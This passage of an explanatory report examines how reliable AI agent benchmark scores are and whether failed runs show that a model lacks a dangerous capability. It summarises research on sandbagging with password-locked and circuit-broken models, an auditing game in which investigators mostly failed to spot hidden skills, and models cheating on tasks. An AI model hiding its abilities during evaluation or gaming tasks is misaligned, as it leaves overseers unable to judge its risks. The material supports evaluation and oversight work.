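Finally, evaluators have to regrade every model, not just one as in the manual audit of FrontierPhysics, because a correction estimated once may not fit them all. In Chen's τ-bench archive, the correction averaged 28.8 points but ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 between agents. Subtracting the average from every score would have left DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in first place, but the regrade put it third.

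### Reporting a range when evidence is missing

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a run succeeded, because the record doesn't include the final state. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, sort completed runs into those whose stored evidence supports success, those whose evidence contradicts it, and those that are unknown. With *P* supported successes and *U* unknown runs out of *N*, they report the range

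*P*/*N* to (*P* + *U*)/*N*.

The lower end treats every unknown run as a failure, and the upper end treats every one as a success.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

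The AndroidWorld range is wide because half of the records lack the phone's final state. The upper end matters most for studying failures, because it implies that only 34.1% of the runs demonstrably failed, compared with the 39.0% that the benchmark recorded as failures.

On τ³-bench retail, almost nothing is missing, yet the reported score lies outside the range. The grader's verdict disagreed with the recorded actions in 24 of the 300 records. The evidence suggests that the reported failure rate of 23% is too low and should be at least 29%.

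The range's accuracy depends on the checklists used to sort the runs and on reviewers admitting when they can't tell. The range also doesn't allow for chance. Dong, Ma and colleagues found that missing screenshots changed verdicts in their computer-use audit, so they recommend that benchmarks publish screenshots, tool results and state changes alongside scores.

Grading software can also count missing evidence as failure. *AgentEval* (2026) took 192 τ-bench retail runs, of which 187 had completed the product return the customer wanted, and hid the fields needed to check this. An ordinary checker marked all 192 as failures, which would have given a score of 0%. A checker that first looked for the required fields marked them all as unknown. Its score would have been a range from 0% to 100%, which is useless for ranking agents but not misleading.

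### Variation between runs

Scores also vary by chance, even when no task or grader is at fault. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two agent harnesses. A score computed from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' temperature set to zero. Small early differences between runs grew into different approaches to the task.

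If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Ten runs per task would reduce this to about 1.3. Extra runs don't correct grading errors, though, so the resulting estimate can be precise but wrong. A test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention will reject the same correct patch every time.

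The choice of tasks is another source of random variation in a score. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the similar tasks it could have included. Claims about what a model can do in general depend on the broader accuracy, which is more uncertain. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and rerunning the same tasks removes only part of it.

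*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compares grading errors with chance on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. It uses the strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS*, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. When the researchers instead deleted the same share of passes at random, about 8 pairs also reversed, so the reversals don't prove that bad tests had produced the wrong order. The original order of neighbours was mostly noise, and almost any change of this size would reshuffle it. The corrected order of neighbours is therefore no more trustworthy than the original.

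The correction did reduce the number of top-30 agents that were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, from 23 to five. Dong, Zhan and Hu had no per-agent data on false rejections, so they simulated them. Applying the same false-rejection rate to every agent, from 5% to 25%, didn't separate any neighbouring pair.

They recommend publishing tiers instead of ranks, with agents that the benchmark can't distinguish placed in the same tier. Their method puts the current top ten on SWE-bench Verified, which span 3.6 points, in a single tier.

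## Using failed runs to argue that a model lacks a capability

A false rejection can lower a model's rank on a leaderboard, but when a developer cites failed runs as evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the same error can hide the ability the test was meant to detect.

In 2024, OpenAI's policy allowed it to release a model only if it rated the risk as "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. OpenAI's *o1 system card* rated o1-preview as low risk for cybersecurity, based on hacking challenges that the model could attempt 12 times each. The final version of o1-preview solved none of the university-level challenges and 7.3% of the professional ones. Three months later, OpenAI's card for the full o1 model (2024) reported o1-preview's results as 25% and 16%. The challenges or test settings may have changed. The higher scores probably wouldn't have changed the decision about o1-preview,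 because OpenAI also rated o1 as low risk with scores of 13% on both sets. But when scores can change this much between reports, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

Developers also have less reason to check whether a grader is too strict when a low score is what allows a release. An Anthropic researcher reported the grading faults in CORE-Bench, but those faults had been lowering an Anthropic model's score, so the company stood to gain from correcting them.

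### The chance of finding a capability that is there

Sound tasks and graders ensure that a correct solution would pass, but not that the evaluators got the model to produce one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Failed runs show only that the model didn't exhibit the capability under the test conditions.

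To get from there to "the model doesn't possess it", evaluators need to know how likely their procedure was to reveal the capability if the model had it. Call this probability the procedure's sensitivity, *d*. If *h* is the probability before the test that the model has the capability, and a model without it never passes, then the probability after a failed evaluation is

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

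For a capability that seemed 30% likely beforehand, this gives:

| Sensitivity | Chance that the model has the capability after failing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Repeating runs raises sensitivity only if the earlier failures were partly due to chance. Evaluators can estimate sensitivity only by applying the full procedure to models known to have the capability. This test is a positive control for the whole evaluation.

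### Reference models

METR's 2024 guidelines propose the simplest version of this control. Evaluators run their whole procedure, including the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and treatment of failures, on a familiar model such as GPT-4 and check that the score is about what they expect. METR planned to specify a target score after a full trial.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that independent evaluators first run a small set of questions and compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that the provider is serving the model in a degraded state, for example with its weights stored at low precision or its messages wrongly formatted. It may also mean that the developer used a better harness.

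A reference model can only reveal harness faults that affect it. A harness may work well with an older model and badly with a new one, as happened when METR tested o1-preview.

### METR's test of o1-preview

METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and its testing ended on 9 September. OpenAI reported that, in METR's basic agent harness, the model did worse than public models. It struggled to use the tools and respond to feedback from the environment, but seemed better than public models at writing code in one step and making sensible plans.

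METR then adapted the harness, partly by having the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time, did with the basic harness. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. So a reference check with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have given the expected score and missed the problem.

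METR found no evidence that o1-preview was better than the best public model, but it would not state an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. It gave three reasons: the model's reasoning and planning seemed strong, a little work on the harness had raised its performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of the failures reflected fundamental limitations. It expected more computation per task or a little fine-tuning to improve performance further.

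Other models showed the same pattern. METR had earlier looked at about 150 failures by GPT-4o and judged about half plausibly fixable. When METR tested a version of the full o1 later in 2024, it estimated that about 70% of the failures were likely spurious, even after tailoring the harness. Many came from using the tools incorrectly, and METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. We can't conclude that o1 would have passed 70% of the tasks it failed, because METR's "spurious" category is broad and a repaired run can still fail for another reason. But with so many doubtful failures, the score was weak evidence of the most the model could do. OpenAI also describes the results of its own dangerous-capability tests as a lower bound, since further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more.

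### Password-locked models

Ordinary reference models show their abilities readily. A harder control is a model that has a skill but normally doesn't show it, and Greenblatt and colleagues built models like this in 2024 to test methods of elicitation. They fine-tuned a capable model to do two things:

1. On an ordinary prompt, imitate the answers of a much weaker model.
2. On a prompt that contains a password, answer as well as it can.

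The result is a password-locked model. An evaluator who doesn't know the password tries to get good answers from it, and the researchers compare the resulting score with the model's score when it is given the password. METR's guidelines suggest, but don't require, running an entire evaluation on such a model to confirm that the lock doesn't change the final score.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming problems, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of mistakes in code. For programming, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a very weak model. They then tried several ways to recover the hidden skill by training:

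| What the evaluator has | What happened |
|---|---|
| Good worked answers | One was often enough to recover most of the skill on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. |
| Worked answers from a mediocre model | Scores stayed below the full level, however many answers they used. |
| Good answers from one locked subject | The skill usually returned in the other locked subjects too. |
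| Good answers from a subject that wasn't locked | This had little effect. |
| Only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones | Reinforcement learning often recovered most of the skill, but failed if the model's visible answers were too poor. |

The last result occurred because reinforcement learning works by rewarding good answers that the model happens to produce. Pythia-1B's answers in mathematics were so bad that there was almost nothing to reward.

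The results are encouraging if evaluators have good examples of the skill. They may have none for the most worrying capabilities, particularly if the model is better than any available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. Their result with mediocre examples weakens any conclusion from that test.

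Password-locked skills may also be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, because the researchers trained the strong behaviour into the model just before hiding it. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning.

### Harder locks and a blind test

Later researchers made the hidden skill harder to recover. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills but that activation steering, which edits a model's internal signals as it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes the finding about steering. Its own steering method did as well as fine-tuning when eleven password-locked models were tested on multiple-choice questions.

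However, the method recovered nothing from circuit-broken models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes these as password-locked models that researchers train further so that the model's internal state also differs when the password is missing. The same method can therefore succeed every time on one kind of hidden skill and fail completely on another.

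In all these experiments, the evaluators knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave one team five models and asked which were underperforming and on which tests. Two were password-locked and three were harmless. Each locked model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given the password, to confirm that it had the skill.

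The investigators first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one of the locked models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In a second phase of 80 hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

Training did much better at recovering the skill than these results suggest. A single correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore every locked model's full performance. The investigators still struggled to tell the locked models from the harmless ones, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Those improvements are useful to an evaluator who wants an upper limit on capability, because they show that the harmless models' earlier scores were also too low.

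The example worked only if it came from a test on which the model was underperforming, which matches what Greenblatt and colleagues found with subjects that weren't locked. Training the models not to refuse didn't work. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the same kind of task as the test for now, but they caution that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to correct than a password-locked one. They tested only ten models, including those in a practice round, so they give no detection rate.

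### Refusals, cheating and small budgets

A model can underperform without any plan to deceive. Taylor and colleagues mention two ways ordinary training might cause this. A developer may try to erase dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing openly, after which it complies but does the work badly.

Kirgis and colleagues cite work from the UK institute that separates hard refusals, in which the model declines, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. Benchmarks usually record both as failures, although neither shows that the model can't do the work. OpenAI therefore also tested versions of o1 without the additional safety training. In its guidance, the international network asks evaluators to report whether safeguards were on, and to describe any attempts to bypass them and the effects.

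How cheating is scored matters in a similar way. METR's main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol counted cheating attempts as failures, so it can't serve as an upper limit. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting them as successes pushed the estimate beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, so that doesn't give a usable limit either. Rerunning the tasks with the shortcuts removed would be more informative than either scoring rule.

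A model that fails a task may also have had too small a token budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which hacking agents' success kept rising as their token budgets grew over several orders of magnitude. When success rises this way, failure at one budget is weak evidence that the model would fail with ten times as much. A claim that a model can't do a task therefore has to state the budget, which should be at least as large as a serious attacker could afford.

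### Official guidance

The US standards agency NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff who test language models and agents. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March. In July, the international network based its own guidance on the draft, still citing the initial version.

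The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers much of what evaluators need for a claim of inability:

- *Tasks.* Inspect the questions by hand where possible, and check that their difficulty suits the purpose.
- *Elicitation.* Adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, the guidance suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.
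- *Graders.* Compare automatic verdicts with human judgement on a representative sample.
- *Transcripts.* Keep full logs, read failed runs in particular, and look for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals.
- *Test awareness.* Report any sign that the model knew it was being tested. A model that never mentions it may still have noticed.

Separating the tuning questions from the test questions mostly prevents scores that are too high, while the other checks can also catch scores that are too low. But the guidance doesn't include running reference solutions or password-locked models, and interpreting results is outside its scope. It also doesn't fully cover agents, for which it refers readers to METR's guidelines and the checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, among others. An evaluator could follow all of the guidance and still have no estimate of how often the procedure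 misses a capability the model has.

### Whether controls can show absence

Critics can reasonably object that no set of controls is enough to show that a model lacks a capability. A success proves that a model can do something, but after a failure there is always another prompt, tool or training method to try. Greenblatt and colleagues concede this about their own definition, under which a model has a capability if even one hard-to-find prompt brings it out. METR's guidelines also concede that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that greatly improves performance within a week.

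METR asks evaluators for a declaration rather than proof. They state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover what further work might add. Others can then check the declaration by trying to beat the score or by comparing the forecast with what people later achieve with the model.

Controls can put a number on part of the remaining doubt. If a procedure recovers the hidden skill in all of *n* locked models, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is

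1 − 0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Reference-grafting had eleven successes out of eleven, which gives a limit of 28%. At that limit, a capability that seemed 30% likely before the test could still be about 11% likely after a failure. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 72 successes in a row. Few evaluators could run that many full agent evaluations, though they could test the elicitation method separately on smaller tasks.

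The calculation assumes that the model under test resembles the controls. Reference-grafting shows how badly this assumption can fail, because the 28% limit from the password-locked models would have been useless for the circuit-broken ones. Adding more locks of the same kind narrows the interval but doesn't make it more relevant to a different kind of model. It would be better to use several kinds of hidden skill, including some made by people who don't know which elicitation methods the evaluators plan to use.

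The critics are right that controls can't prove a capability is absent, but a decision to release a model depends on whether the remaining probability that it has the capability is small enough for the harm in question. A probability of 11% might be acceptable for a minor nuisance and far too high for help with a biological weapon. Without controls, evaluators have no measured sensitivity to put into the formula, and the failed runs may have changed the probability very little.

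Any such estimate also becomes outdated, because it describes what people could get from the model with the tools and methods available at the time of the test. If the developer later adds a better harness or a larger budget, or if outsiders can fine-tune the model, the evaluators need to rerun the test and its controls.
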